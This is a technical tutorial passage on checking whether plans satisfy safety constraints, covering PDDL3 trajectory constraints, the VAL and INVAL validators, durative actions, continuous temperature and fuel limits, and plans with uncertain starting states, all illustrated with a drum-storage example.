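Call the robot rule R. When the robot is in street 5, R becomes (¬lot2 U house4) ∧ R. If the robot next goes to house 4, the first part becomes true and only R remains. If it goes to lot 2 instead, the first part becomes false and makes the whole formula false, which shows that the move to lot 2 broke the rule. After the last state, a remaining G formula counts as satisfied, while a remaining F or U formula, or anything postponed by an X, counts as failed.

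The two formulas in this example correspond to the automaton's two modes. Building the automaton in advance makes each later step a table look-up, but in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Progression produces only the formulas needed for the given plan, so it is the better choice for checking a single plan against a complicated rule.

### The drum plan by hand

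Suppose the store has two rules. The invariant is that A and B never share a bay. The ordering constraint is that A must visit the scale before it enters bay 2. In PDDL3, this constraint is (sometime-before (in A bay2) (in A scale)). As before, A starts in bay 1 and B in bay 2, and the goal is to have A in bay 2 and B in bay 3. The plan has three moves.

| Step | Precondition | New state | Same bay? | A in bay 2? | "Earlier" bit after the test |
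|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | A in 1, B in 2 | no | no | unset |
| 1. move(A, 1, scale) | in(A, 1): true | A on scale, B in 2 | no | no | set |
| 2. move(B, 2, 3) | in(B, 2): true | A on scale, B in 3 | no | no | set |
| 3. move(A, scale, 2) | in(A, scale): true | A in 2, B in 3 | no | yes | set |

The bit is already set when A enters bay 2 at step 3, so the ordering constraint holds. The invariant holds in all four states and the final state satisfies the goal, so the plan passes.

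Swapping the last two moves breaks the invariant, because A then arrives in bay 2 while B is still there. The ordering constraint still holds, since A has been on the scale. Leaving out the first move and taking A straight from bay 1 to bay 2 at the end gives the B-first plan, which was safe when the drum rule was the only rule. That plan now fails in its last state, where A is in bay 2 and the bit is unset.

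### What the report should contain

For the plan with the last two moves swapped, a useful report would look something like this:

```
FAILED: safety constraint violated
Constraint:   drums-apart (A and B never share a bay)
Where:        after step 2 of 3, move(A, scale, 2)
Facts:        in(A, 2)   true since step 2
              in(B, 2)   true since the start
Not checked:  step 3, goal
```

The line about facts matters because the action at the violating step is often only part of the cause. Here A's move completes the hazard, but the mistake could equally be leaving B where it was. The checker has to store the step that last changed each fact so that it can print since when the fact has been true.

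A program can work out from the formula which facts made it false. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in *VAL* how their validator explains failed preconditions. It goes through the formula part by part and produces advice about which facts would have to change. If an "and" fails, the advice lists the false parts, all of which must become true. If an "or" fails, making any one part true is enough. A "not" reverses this. If "not (p and q)" fails, p and q are both true and one of them has to become false. For bay 2, the drum rule is "not (in(A, 2) and in(B, 2))", so the advice would be to make in(A, 2) or in(B, 2) false. Howey and colleagues stress that the advice identifies conditions but doesn't choose actions to bring them about.

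A broken ordering constraint needs a different explanation because the fault is something that didn't happen. For the B-first plan, the report should show that A entered bay 2 at step 2 and that in(A, scale) was not true in any earlier state. When "sometime-after" fails, the report should include the step that created the obligation, such as the one that took the lid off.

When a plan passes, the report also needs more than the word "valid". Feather and Smith learned this in the late 1990s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where they built an automatic plan checker for Deep Space 1. The spacecraft, launched in 1998, carried a planner meant to help control it for six days without intervention from the ground. The planner had over 200 timing constraints on activities. For example, every idle period of the ion engine had to come directly between two periods of thrust.

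Their checker loaded the plan's activities into a database instead of simulating states, and a translator turned each constraint into a query, such as whether every idle period ends exactly when some thrust period begins. Smith, one of the planning experts, used it to check the plans from thousands of test cases. A typical plan took about two minutes.

The planning experts asked for three kinds of detail about constraints that held. The first was which constraints a plan had exercised, because a rule about thrusting holds trivially in a plan with no thrusting. The second was a justification, such as which thrust period followed each idle period. The third was a list of the requirements left for the next plan to satisfy, since each plan covered only part of the mission (a week, for example). A drum checker could give the first kind of detail by counting how often each condition came true.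 A count of zero for "A enters bay 2" would mean that the plan never tested the ordering rule.

Feather and Smith also had to find mistakes in the checker. When it reported many anomalies in one plan, the cause was usually a misunderstanding of the planner's notation, since real errors were rare. Errors that the checker missed were harder to find, so they put deliberate mistakes into good plans to see whether it caught them. The planner's restricted language had sometimes forced the planning experts to split a simple rule into several constraints, so the experts also wrote the original rule as a single database query and ran it on the plans.

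### What the check costs

For a plan of n actions, let P be the average cost of testing a precondition, E the cost of applying an action's effects, and C the cost of testing all the constraints once. The loop then costs

n(P + E) + (n + 1)C

plus the parsing and the final tests. Preconditions and effects usually involve only a few facts, so the total is roughly the length of the plan times the cost of testing the constraints.

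C depends mainly on how many objects a constraint ranges over. Suppose a store has ten drums and ten bays, and no two drums may ever share a bay. With 45 pairs of drums and ten bays, the rule has 450 cases to test in each state. A plan of 100 moves passes through 101 states, so it requires 101 × 450 = 45,450 tests. A checker can reduce this by testing only the cases that mention a fact the last action changed. This is sound for all five PDDL3 operators in the table, but not for formulas with X, where the next state matters even if nothing relevant has changed in it.

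Finding a plan is much harder than checking one, because a planner may have to explore a large number of the possible arrangements. In general, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the worst problems. Feather and Smith decided to build a checker because of this difference, reasoning that a database would only have to answer queries about one given plan, not search for one.

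Published running times are consistent with this, although they come from different tasks and computers. Bui and colleagues measured a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan for their precondition check, on a small computer designed for robots. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* describes a check that takes milliseconds. Fan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and two search planners 48 deliberately hard problems in each of two domains, with a limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5.2 solved them all but took about 102 seconds on average. Fast Downward, one of the search planners, solved 13 in one domain and 7 in the other. Even if constraint tests made a check a thousand times slower than Bui and colleagues' check, it would add almost nothing to planning time.

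The computation needed for the check grows linearly with the length of the plan, but some problems need very long plans. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and a checker has to go through every one.

### Whether to continue after a failure

The pseudocode stops at the first failure of any kind, but it could continue after a constraint violation, because the action was applicable and the next state is well defined. A checker that continues can list every violation in the plan and show how long each one lasts. In the A-first plan, the drums share a bay only in s₁. An invariant that fails in one state often fails in the next few, so the report should combine consecutive failures into one entry with a first and a last state.

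A failed precondition is different, because the model doesn't define what happens next. Suppose A is in bay 1 and B in bay 2, and the plan begins with move(A, 3, 2), which is impossible because A isn't in bay 3. A checker that wants to continue has two simple options:

- It can apply the effects anyway. Removing in(A, 3) changes nothing and adding in(A, 2) puts A in bays 1 and 2 at once. Since B is also in bay 2, the checker reports that the plan has broken the drum rule.
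- It can skip the action. The drums stay where they were, and the checker reports no violation.

So the same plan breaks the safety rule under one convention and satisfies it under the other. Neither result predicts what a real robot would do. It might stop at bay 3, or pick up another drum there.

Existing tools don't always make clear whether a failed action still changes the state. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, whose engine continues after errors, first describes the state as updating only when an action's precondition is satisfied. Its gift basket example implies the opposite, because a candle placed in a closed basket can count towards the goal only if the failed action's effects apply. In its results on a benchmark of 100 household tasks, plans by the language model Qwen3-8B reached the goal in 87.0% of cases when errors like this didn't count against them, but in only 72.0% when they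 did.

A sensible default is to continue after a constraint violation and stop at a failed precondition. The checker can continue past a failed precondition if a developer wants to see more of a broken plan, but anything it finds after that point is a debugging hint and shouldn't count as evidence that the plan is safe or unsafe.

### Which failure to report first

The loop finds a plan's failures in the order they occur, because it tests the constraints in s₀, then the first precondition, then the constraints in s₁, and so on. If a plan breaks the drum rule at step 2 and has an impossible action at step 5, the loop finds the violation first. A checker that stops at an impossible action misses any violation that comes later in the plan.

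Comparing plans requires ranking the categories. Fan and colleagues use five, from worst to best: format error, safety violation, failed precondition, goal not reached and success. They rank safety violations as worse than failed preconditions because the safety rules are explicit, whereas an inapplicable action doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe state. *SLoSa* ranks these two the other way round. Fan and colleagues' order makes more sense for a robot that refuses impossible actions, because a plan with a failed precondition stops, while an unsafe plan continues into the hazard.

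Their training rewards follow this ranking, and within a category a plan earns more the later it first fails. They measure how far a plan gets against the length of a reference solution. Measuring against the plan's own length would let a model raise its score by writing shorter plans. They also require that the reward ranges of different categories never overlap, but some do in their published settings. A failed precondition earns between −0.6 and −0.3 and a missed goal between −0.4 and −0.1, so a plan with an impossible action near its end can earn more than an executable plan that achieves none of its goals.

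### VAL and INVAL

Most of this work can be left to an existing validator. The standard one is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox developed for the 2002 International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. A user runs it with the domain file, the problem file and one or more plans:

```
validate -v domain.pddl problem.pddl plan.pddl
```

Without any options, VAL reports only that a plan has failed, as Howey and colleagues explain. With -v, it names the failed actions and adds the repair advice. King's College London's *VAL* page describes several other options. The option -e gives an error report for the full plan without the rest of the verbose output, and -l produces a formatted report with charts. With -c, VAL continues after a failed precondition, though the plan still counts as failed. The page notes one exception, that actions which interfere with each other at the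 same moment do not take effect, which suggests that other failed actions do.

VAL has handled PDDL3 since version 3.3. The page lists trajectory constraints among the features of version 4.1, from May 2006, but doesn't specify which operators work. Fan and colleagues used VAL to check plans against constraints with "always", "sometime-before" and "at-most-once", including some that range over all objects of a type. For other operators or unusual combinations, it's worth first testing VAL on a plan known to break the rule.

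VAL's messages are harder to use than its verdicts. Fan and colleagues needed to know why each plan had failed, so they searched the output for particular phrases:

| Text in VAL's output | Category |
|---|---|
| "Plan valid" | success |
| "bad operator in plan", "no matching action defined" or "type problem with proposition" | format error |
| "goal not satisfied" | goal not reached |
| "plan failed to execute" and "unsatisfied precondition" | failed precondition |
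| "plan failed to execute" alone | safety violation |

The last row is an inference. Fan and colleagues found no specific message for a broken constraint that they could search for, so they counted a plan as unsafe if it had failed to execute and the output mentioned no precondition. "Failed to execute" is misleading here, because a plan like the A-first one can be executed. The method works as long as nothing else produces the same output. But if someone runs the validator without the detailed messages, a failed precondition could look like a safety violation. According to King's College London, VAL also lists some plans as "queries" because the reason they failed isn't clear, and a script has to keep these separate.

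A more reliable method is to run VAL twice, once with the constraints and once without them. If the plan is valid without the constraints and fails with them, it must have broken at least one. Running VAL again with one constraint at a time shows which ones. Each run takes so little compute that this is practical even for thousands of plans.

Haslum wrote *INVAL* to cross-check VAL. It is a separate Lisp implementation, designed to follow the published definition of PDDL as simply as possible. If the two validators agree, a user can have more confidence in the result, and if they disagree, one of them has a bug or the definition is ambiguous. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) also favour simplicity, arguing that VAL's optimisations for speed sometimes make it hard to see whether the code matches the definition. In their experiments *INVAL* was substantially slower. It also can't check plans with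 timed actions.

For each plan, *INVAL* prints a line with "valid" or "not valid", the plan's cost, and the numbers of actions and steps. Its main program passes the problem's constraints to the validation routine, but its documentation doesn't list the supported operators, so a test with a known bad plan is even more important than with VAL. The -c option could confuse someone who switches between the two tools. It makes VAL continue after a failed precondition, but in *INVAL* it turns on type checking, which is off by default. *INVAL* also has an experimental option, -ignore, that makes it overlook undefined actions and surplus arguments. A safety check should never use this option, because a misspelt action would no longer count as an error.

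## Unordered steps, simultaneous actions and continuous change

The checking loop goes through actions in a fixed order and assumes that nothing changes between one action and the next. Many plans leave the order of some steps open, include simultaneous actions, or involve quantities that change gradually, such as temperature. Any of these can produce an unsafe state that the loop never tests.

### Every permitted order has to be safe

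A *partially ordered plan* is a set of actions with ordering requirements between some of them. The actions can be carried out in any order that meets those requirements. Suppose a planner returns the two drum moves, move(A, 1, 2) and move(B, 2, 3), with no ordering requirement between them. The plan is unsafe because it allows A to move first. Adding the requirement that B moves first makes it safe.

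Running the loop on every order of a plan with unordered steps is practical only when there are few such steps. Ten unordered steps have 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which would take about 29 seconds to check at the speed of Bui and colleagues' precondition check. Twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take over 600,000 years.

A checker can often avoid this by merging orders that lead to the same state, because only the current state and the remaining steps matter for an invariant. Twenty unordered steps have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of completed steps. If no step undoes another's effects, each set leads to one state, so the checker has about a million states to test. This is manageable, but the number for sixty steps is not. For an ordering constraint, the checker also has to keep the memory bits with each state, which can increase the number of states.

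### What Nebel and Bäckström proved

Some questions about partially ordered plans can be answered without going through the possible orders of their steps. Nebel and Bäckström (1994) identified these questions in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*. Their results depend on whether effects are unconditional, meaning that an action always has the same preconditions and effects. Their example of a conditional effect is a robot's charging action, which fills a nearly empty battery but damages a full one.

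| Question about a partially ordered plan | Difficulty if effects are unconditional |
|---|---|
| Is it executable and goal-reaching in every order? | polynomial |
| Does a given fact hold at a given point in every order, if actions with failed preconditions do nothing? | co-NP-complete |
| Does the fact hold there in at least one order, if actions with failed preconditions do nothing? | NP-complete |
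| Is every order executable up to a given point, with a given fact true there? | polynomial |
| Is at least one order executable? | NP-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A single well-chosen order is enough to prove a "yes" to the NP-complete questions or a "no" to the co-NP-complete one, but every known method for finding such an order takes exponential time on the worst problems. If conditional effects are allowed, validating the whole plan also becomes co-NP-complete.

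A question about one fact can be harder than a question about the whole plan because of how failed preconditions are treated. In Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy's earlier formalisation of the single-fact question, an action whose precondition fails simply has no effect. Nebel and Bäckström's hardness proof relies on this. Each action in the proof moves a token along one arrow of a network, or does nothing if the token isn't at the start of that arrow. Different orders send the token along different routes, and the ordering requirements exclude any route that uses both arrows of a forbidden pair. Asking whether the token can reach a certain place is then the same as asking whether there is a path without forbidden pairs, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The proof works even if every action has only one precondition, makes one fact true and makes one fact false.

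When a plan has to be executable in every order, no action ever passes without effect, and a simple test is enough. For each precondition p of each action e, the test requires that:

1. p holds initially, or an action that must come before e makes it true.
2. No action that could come either before or after e makes p false.
3. If an action that must come before e makes p false, another action that must come between the two makes p true again.

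The goal counts as the precondition of an imaginary last action. Nebel and Bäckström proved that the test is correct as long as every precondition in the plan passes, even though it looks circular because it assumes that the actions that make p true can themselves be executed.

The unordered drum plan passes. Each drum starts where its move requires it to be, and neither move disturbs the other's precondition or undoes the goal. So the plan is valid in either order, even though one order is unsafe.

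### Safety constraints with a quick test

The fourth row of the table is the useful one for safety. If a checker rejects a plan whenever a precondition fails in any order of the steps, it can decide in polynomial time whether a fact always holds just before or just after a particular action. For example, it can check that the fan is running whenever someone takes the lid off drum A. By testing the initial state and repeating the test after every action, it can check that one fact, or each of several facts, holds throughout the plan. It can also check that a single fact never holds, if the model includes the opposite fact. "The lid is never off" becomes "closed(A) always holds", provided that every action affecting the lid updates both facts.

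Rules about combinations of facts are harder to check. Nebel and Bäckström note that it is NP-hard to decide whether a set of facts could all hold at once before some action, even in a plan that is executable in every order and has only unconditional effects. They leave the proof to the reader.

The drum rule concerns a combination, but it is easier than the general case because it only forbids two facts from holding together. It can be written as a precondition on each move, so that A may enter bay 2 only if the fact "B is not in bay 2" holds. That fact is false at the start. Moving B makes it true, but nothing requires B to move before A, so the precondition fails requirement 1 and the test rejects the plan. If the planner requires B to move first, the plan passes. The rule that A must visit the scale first works the same way, with weighed(A) as the precondition.

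This doesn't work for a rule that three drums must never share a bay. The precondition for moving one drum would be that at least one of the other two is elsewhere. The polynomial result doesn't cover preconditions containing an "or", so the checker has to fall back on merging states.

### When both drums move at once

A timed plan can have several actions at the same moment. In PDDL, a *happening* is a time point at which one or more actions start, end or take effect. Fox and Long let actions share a happening only if no action's effects involve a fact that appears in another's precondition and no two actions set the same fact to opposite values. They call this rule "no moving targets".

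The two drum moves don't interfere, because one involves only facts about A and the other only facts about B, so the validator applies both sets of effects at once and goes straight from the initial state to the goal state. Gerevini and Long define a trajectory as having one state per happening, and "always" tests only those states. The drum rule holds in both the initial state and the goal state, so the plan passes. By the same logic, the drums can swap places in a store with only two bays, which is impossible when they move one at a time.

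Whether the drums meet depends on whether A arrives before B has left. The model doesn't contain that information, so passing the check is not evidence that the drums stay apart. A stricter check would treat the simultaneous actions as unordered and test each order. *Over All, PDDL Semantics is Simultaneously Simple and Hard to Get Right*, by Gigante, Micheli and colleagues, uses the term *linearization* for a version of a plan that puts simultaneous events in sequence without changing the order of any others. The drum plan has two linearizations, and the one in which A moves first breaks the rule.

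Writing the drum rule as a precondition also catches the problem. A's move would then depend on whether B is in bay 2 at the moment B's move changes that fact. This breaks the rule against moving targets, so the validator rejects the plan. Here the precondition is stricter than the "always" constraint, although the two agree when drums move one at a time.

### Actions that take time

PDDL2.1 also has *durative actions*, which have a start, an end and a duration. Their effects on facts happen at the start or the end. A condition can apply "at start", "at end" or "over all", which means throughout the time in between. For example, suppose workers ventilate a drum by taking its lid off for 20 minutes, and the extractor fan has to run while they do so:

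```
(:durative-action ventilate
  :parameters (?d - drum)
  :duration (= ?duration 20)
  :condition (over all (fan-on))
  :effect (and (at start (open ?d))
               (at end (not (open ?d)))))
```

Suppose a plan starts this action at minute 10 and ends it at minute 30, but switches the fan off at minute 20 and on again at minute 22. The fan is running when the action starts and ends, so a check of only those two moments would pass. Fox and Long's validation procedure splits the durative action into two instantaneous actions, one for its start and one for its end, and tests the "over all" condition midway between each pair of neighbouring happenings. The happenings here are at minutes 10, 20, 22 and 30, so the tests are at 15, 21 and 26, and the one at 21 fails. One test per gap is enough because facts can change only at happenings.

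An "over all" condition doesn't cover the start and end of the action. Fox and Long chose this so that, for example, a truck can drive off at the instant when loading finishes. In the drum store, a plan can therefore switch off the fan at exactly minute 30, as the lid goes back on. If the fan has to be running at that moment too, the action also needs the condition "at end (fan-on)". With that condition, switching off the fan counts as interference unless it happens after minute 30.

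It's also easy to leave out an "over all" condition that safety requires. In Fox and Long's truck-loading action, the crane holds the cargo from the start and must hold it at the end, but doesn't have to hold it in between. They chose this so that a plan could use the crane for something else in the meantime. The same model would be dangerous for a heavy load hanging above a walkway.

Durations can expose the danger in the drum plan again. Fox and Long recommend "conservative updating" for resources. An action uses up a resource at its start, even if the real consumption is gradual, and anything it produces becomes available only at its end. If space in a bay is treated this way, a move occupies the destination from the start and frees the source only at the end. If both drum moves start at minute 10, A occupies bays 1 and 2 from that moment and B occupies bays 2 and 3. Both occupy bay 2,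 so "always" now detects the violation.

The rule against moving targets does not apply to "over all" conditions, which has another strange consequence. Suppose that opening a drum requires the fan to run throughout, and that running the fan requires an open drum throughout. Neither action can start first, but the plan is valid if both start at exactly the same moment. Gigante and colleagues tested seven planners on small problems that required this kind of coincidence. Each planner wrongly reported at least one problem as unsolvable or failed to finish. William Cushing had argued in 2012 that such plans reveal a flaw in PDDL2.1, since exact simultaneity is physically impossible. Gigante and colleagues take no side. A safety check should reject a plan that works only with perfect timing, even if the plan is valid under the official definition.

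### A limit broken between two safe readings

Facts change in jumps, but temperatures and fuel levels change gradually, and a PDDL2.1 action can describe this by giving a rate of change. Suppose a heater warms drum A, and its output falls steadily until the drum starts to cool. The temperature starts at 20 degrees, the rate of change starts at 12 degrees per minute, and the rate drops by 2 every minute. The drum must not exceed 50 degrees:

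```
(:durative-action heat
  :parameters (?d - drum)
  :duration (= ?duration 12)
  :condition (over all (<= (temp ?d) 50))
  :effect (and (increase (temp ?d) (* #t (rate ?d)))
               (decrease (rate ?d) (* #t 2))))
```

The symbol #t stands for the time since the action began. After t minutes, the rate is 12 − 2t and the temperature is 20 + 12t − t². This gives 20 degrees at t = 0 and 20 degrees again at t = 12, but 56 degrees at t = 6. To find out when the drum is too hot, solve

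20 + 12t − t² > 50, or t² − 12t + 30 < 0.

The solution is 6 − √6 < t < 6 + √6, or from about t = 3.55 to t = 8.45. The drum is over the limit for nearly five minutes.

If the limit were a PDDL3 "always" constraint, the plan would pass under the published definition, because the trajectory has states only at happenings and the temperature is 20 degrees at both. A limit on a gradually changing quantity therefore belongs in an "over all" condition. If other actions can also change the temperature, one solution is to add an action whose only purpose is to impose this condition from before the first real action until after the last.

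Testing at fixed points, such as the midpoints between happenings, isn't reliable either. With only two happenings, the midpoint is t = 6, when the temperature is 56 degrees and the test finds the violation. But if someone moves drum B at t = 6, the midpoints become t = 3 and t = 9. The temperature is 47 degrees at both, so the test misses the violation because of an unrelated action. As Fox and Long explain, a finite set of test points is enough only if the quantities change linearly and the conditions on them are linear.

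Another option is to replace gradual change with a single jump, but whether this is safe depends on which limit is being checked. Howey and Long (2003), in *Validating plans with continuous effects*, describe a generator that runs for 100 time units and burns one unit of fuel per time unit. It holds only 60 units, so it must be refilled from two 25-unit tanks while it runs, without overflowing. If the model subtracts the fuel used at the start, it never overestimates the amount left, so it is cautious when checking that the generator doesn't run out. But it also makes room for new fuel too early, so the check can pass a plan that overfills the generator.

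In the accurate model, opening the first tank 5 time units after the generator starts causes an overflow. The generator contains 55 units of fuel both when refuelling begins and when it ends, but the fuel exceeds its capacity between 6.91 and 18.09 time units into refuelling. The earliest safe time to open the tank is 6.25 time units after the generator starts. Under a cautious approximation that adds all 25 units of fuel at once, the earliest time is 25 time units after the generator starts.

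That much caution is impractical in some applications. Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, worked on plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander lost in 2003. Its solar panels and battery left so little spare power that plans had to follow the actual charging curves. Small enough steps would also have been accurate, but there would have been too many to write into the domain model.

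### How VAL finds the unsafe interval

Howey and Long describe how VAL checks a condition by looking for the roots of a function instead of using test points. VAL divides the plan at its happenings, so that each piece contains only smooth change. For each piece, it derives every changing quantity as a function of time, then rearranges each condition so that one side is zero. The temperature limit becomes t² − 12t + 30 ≥ 0. If the left side is positive at both ends of the piece and has no root in between, the condition holds throughout.

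The difficult part is finding every root, because missing one could mean accepting an unsafe plan. VAL uses a method based on Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as sign changes in its list of coefficients. If there is exactly one sign change, there is exactly one positive root. Algorithms of this kind transform the polynomial so that the interval of interest corresponds to the positive numbers, then count the sign changes. If there is more than one, they split the interval and try again.

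For the heater, the interval from 0 to 12 gives the transformed polynomial 30x² − 84x + 30. Its coefficients change sign twice (+, −, +), so the result is inconclusive. The half from 0 to 6 gives 30x² − 12x − 6, which has only one sign change, so this half contains exactly one root, as does the other half. Narrowing the intervals further gives the roots 3.55 and 8.45. The method needs a polynomial without repeated roots, so VAL first divides out any repeated factors.

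VAL can handle only some kinds of change exactly. Every quantity is a polynomial in time if no quantity's rate of change depends on the quantity itself, even indirectly, and no rate involves division by a changing quantity. The heater meets this condition because the temperature depends on the rate but not the reverse. A quantity whose rate depends directly on its own value can change exponentially. VAL approximates simple exponentials with polynomials based on Taylor series. The 2003 version couldn't handle two quantities that affect each other's rates, such as the levels of two connected tanks. VAL detects such cases and reports that it can't validate the plan correctly.

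Conditions with "or" need more work, because different parts of the condition may hold at different times. Suppose the drum may exceed 50 degrees as long as the coolant flow is at least 3 litres per minute, and the flow after t minutes is t litres per minute. The drum is at or below 50 degrees until t = 3.55 and again from t = 8.45, and the flow is high enough from t = 3 onwards. At least one part therefore holds throughout the 12 minutes, so the condition is met. If the required flow were 4 litres per minute, neither part would hold between t = 3.55 and t = 4, and the plan would fail.

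If the flow became sufficient at the exact moment the temperature passed 50 degrees, the condition would hold mathematically, but the slightest delay in the coolant would violate it. Howey and Long call such a cover "fractured" and suggest one might prefer to reject these plans as not robust.

When a condition on a changing quantity fails, VAL's repair advice includes the parts of the interval where the condition holds. For the heater, these would be from 0 to 3.55 and from 8.45 to 12. This is more useful than a message saying only that the action failed, because it shows how long the violation lasts and how much the plan has to change.

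### Rounding and small timing errors

Plans give times as finite decimals, but a model may require an action at a time that has no finite decimal form, such as √2 in an example from Fox and Long. A strict validator would then reject every plan that anyone could write down. VAL therefore accepts numerical conditions that hold to within a tolerance, such as 0.01. It uses the same value as the minimum gap between actions that interfere with each other. Because a plan might pass even though it slightly exceeds a safety limit, the limit in the model should be stricter than the real one by more than the tolerance.

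Rounding can also affect which facts are true. *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) extends VAL to *events*, which are changes that the physical world triggers when a condition becomes true. In one example, a plan drains a tank that must not run dry. The plan starts to reduce the flow at time 86, and the event "tank runs dry" occurs. Reducing the flow slightly earlier prevents it. VAL calculates the times of events from roots, which have limited accuracy, so it may treat two very close events as simultaneous or put them in the wrong order. The order can determine which facts are true for the rest of the plan. The limited accuracy also makes the difference between < and ≤ meaningless at the moment a value crosses a threshold.

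The machines and people carrying out the plan usually make much larger errors. If an operator shortens the heating to 3.5 minutes, the drum reaches 49.75 degrees and the plan passes. But if the heater then switches off six seconds late, the drum reaches 50.24 degrees and exceeds the limit.

One of Howey and Long's valid plans for the generator is just as fragile. The generator starts at time 1, the first tank opens at 7.25 and the second at 85.99. If the first tank opens 0.1 time units early, the fuel peaks at 60.1 units and the generator overflows. If the second opens 0.01 late, the generator has already run out of fuel. Their more cautious plan opens the tanks at 26 and 51.01, which keeps the fuel level well within its limits. But only one tank may empty at a time and the first takes 25 time units, so if it opens 0.02 late, it is still emptying when the second is due to open. Opening the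 second tank at 60 instead would leave a gap of 9 time units and still provide enough fuel.

The drum moves have the same weakness if A starts to enter bay 2 at the moment B finishes leaving it. This satisfies the "always" constraint, although any delay to B would bring the drums together. Writing the rule as a precondition forces a gap between the two moves, but the validator's minimum gap may be only 0.01 minutes (0.6 seconds), which settles their order in the model but is too short for a forklift.

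Ideally, a validator would accept a plan only if every slightly mistimed version of it were also valid. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues developed this idea for automata, calling the set of runs close to a given run a "fuzzy tube". Fox and Long considered it for PDDL2.1, but checking such tubes is intractable, so they used the fixed tolerance and minimum gap instead.

A practical substitute is to shift the times in the plan by realistic amounts and run the validator again. One can first move each action to its earliest and latest plausible times, then try random combinations. If 300 random versions all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such shifts break the plan, provided the random shifts resemble the real errors. The shifted versions need the same "over all" conditions and treatment of simultaneous actions as the original. Otherwise the validator will miss unsafe states.

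## Checking many starting states and branching plans at once

The checks so far assume that the planner knows the initial state. Some facts may be unknown, and a plan may have branches that depend on what a robot or program finds out along the way. One plan then has many possible trajectories, and it is safe only if every trajectory is safe.

If n yes-or-no facts are unknown and independent, there are 2ⁿ possible starting states. A checker could run the ordinary loop once for each state. At the speed of Bui and colleagues' precondition check, this would take about 8 seconds for 20 unknown facts, 2.4 hours for 30 and 102 days for 40.

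### Following a formula instead of a state

Suppose again that drum A is in bay 1, nobody knows whether drum B is in bay 2 or bay 3, and the plan is to move A to bay 2. The formula used earlier for this start, in(A, 1) ∧ (in(B, 2) ∨ in(B, 3)), leaves open every fact it doesn't mention. It therefore also covers impossible states, such as B being in both bays at once. That leads to false alarms. If someone looks and finds B in bay 3, the formula becomes in(A, 1) ∧ in(B, 3). This still allows B to be in bay 2 as well, so the checker would reject moving A there. The formula needs a further condition, here called ONE, that each drum is in exactly one place:

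Φ₀ = in(A, 1) ∧ (in(B, 2) ∨ in(B, 3)) ∧ ONE

For each action, the checker then does three things:

1. It tests whether the precondition holds in every possible state. Cimatti and Roveri (2011), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, call plans that fail this test "reckless". Their example is starting to fix an electrical device without being sure that the power is off.
2. It updates the formula. For an action with fixed effects, it removes everything the formula says about the facts that the action sets, and adds their new values.
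3. It tests whether any state that fits the new formula is unsafe.

The precondition of move(A, 1, 2) is in(A, 1), which is part of Φ₀ and so holds in every possible state. The updated formula is

Φ₁ = in(A, 2) ∧ (in(B, 2) ∨ in(B, 3)) ∧ ONE.

As before, this allows one unsafe state, in which in(A, 2) ∧ in(B, 2) holds.

The checker finds the starting state responsible by working backwards, which is called *regression*. It replaces each fact in the unsafe condition with whatever had to be true before the action. The move always makes in(A, 2) true, so that fact requires nothing of the starting state. The move doesn't affect in(B, 2), so B must already have been in bay 2. Together with Φ₀, this leaves only one bad starting state, with A in bay 1 and B in bay 2.

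For ordering constraints, the checker now has to include the memory bit "earlier" in the formula like any other fact. For example, if A may start either in bay 1 or on the scale, and must visit the scale before entering bay 2, the bit is set in some possible states and unset in others.

Actions with uncertain effects can increase the number of possible states. In Cimatti and Roveri's example, one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. Dunking either package may clog the toilet, and a clogged toilet must be flushed before the next dunk. At first, nobody knows which package contains the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged, so there are four possible states. The plan is to flush, dunk package 1, flush, dunk package 2 and flush. The number of possible states goes from 4 to 2, 4, 2, 4 and 2, because each dunk may clog the toilet and each flush removes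 that uncertainty. In both remaining states the bomb is disarmed and the toilet is clear, so the plan is *conformant*, meaning that it works without anyone observing the state.

### Looking before moving

The drum plan can't be repaired simply by moving B out of bay 2 first. If B is already in bay 3, the precondition of move(B, 2, 3) fails. The plan has to find out where B is and then branch:

```
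look in bay 2
if B is there: move(B, 2, 3)
move(A, 1, 2)
```

The result of looking divides the formula into two, and the checker follows each part separately. Every row in the table also includes ONE.

| Point in the plan | If B is in bay 2 | If B is not in bay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| after looking | in(A, 1) ∧ in(B, 2) | in(A, 1) ∧ in(B, 3) |
| after the "if" | in(A, 1) ∧ in(B, 3) | in(A, 1) ∧ in(B, 3) |
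| after move(A, 1, 2) | in(A, 2) ∧ in(B, 3) | in(A, 2) ∧ in(B, 3) |

The drums cannot share a bay in any row, so the plan is safe from both starts. Where branches meet again, the checker can join their formulas with "or". Here the two formulas are the same after the "if", so the checker needs to check the last move only once. Without joining, a plan with k observations could have 2ᵏ paths.

A branching plan can also get stuck because no branch fits the situation. If the camera in bay 2 may be blocked, the plan needs a third branch, such as stopping and asking a person, for when the answer is unclear.

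The lunar base maintenance system in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) marks each fact as true, false or undecided. If the sensors can't confirm whether an action had its intended effect, the affected fact becomes undecided, even if its value was known before. Storing one value per fact is simple, but it loses the connections between facts. If B is in bay 2 or bay 3, both facts are marked undecided, and finding bay 2 empty doesn't settle whether B is in bay 3. The robot may have to look again, although the full formula would imply that B is there.

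Measurements take time, so their robot takes them only before irreversible actions and carries out reversible ones on unconfirmed assumptions. In 21,000 simulated trials with reliable observations, it never performed a hazardous action, while a robot that always acted on its assumptions performed at least one in 7% of those trials. With their approach, the median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under a rule that required confirming every precondition first.

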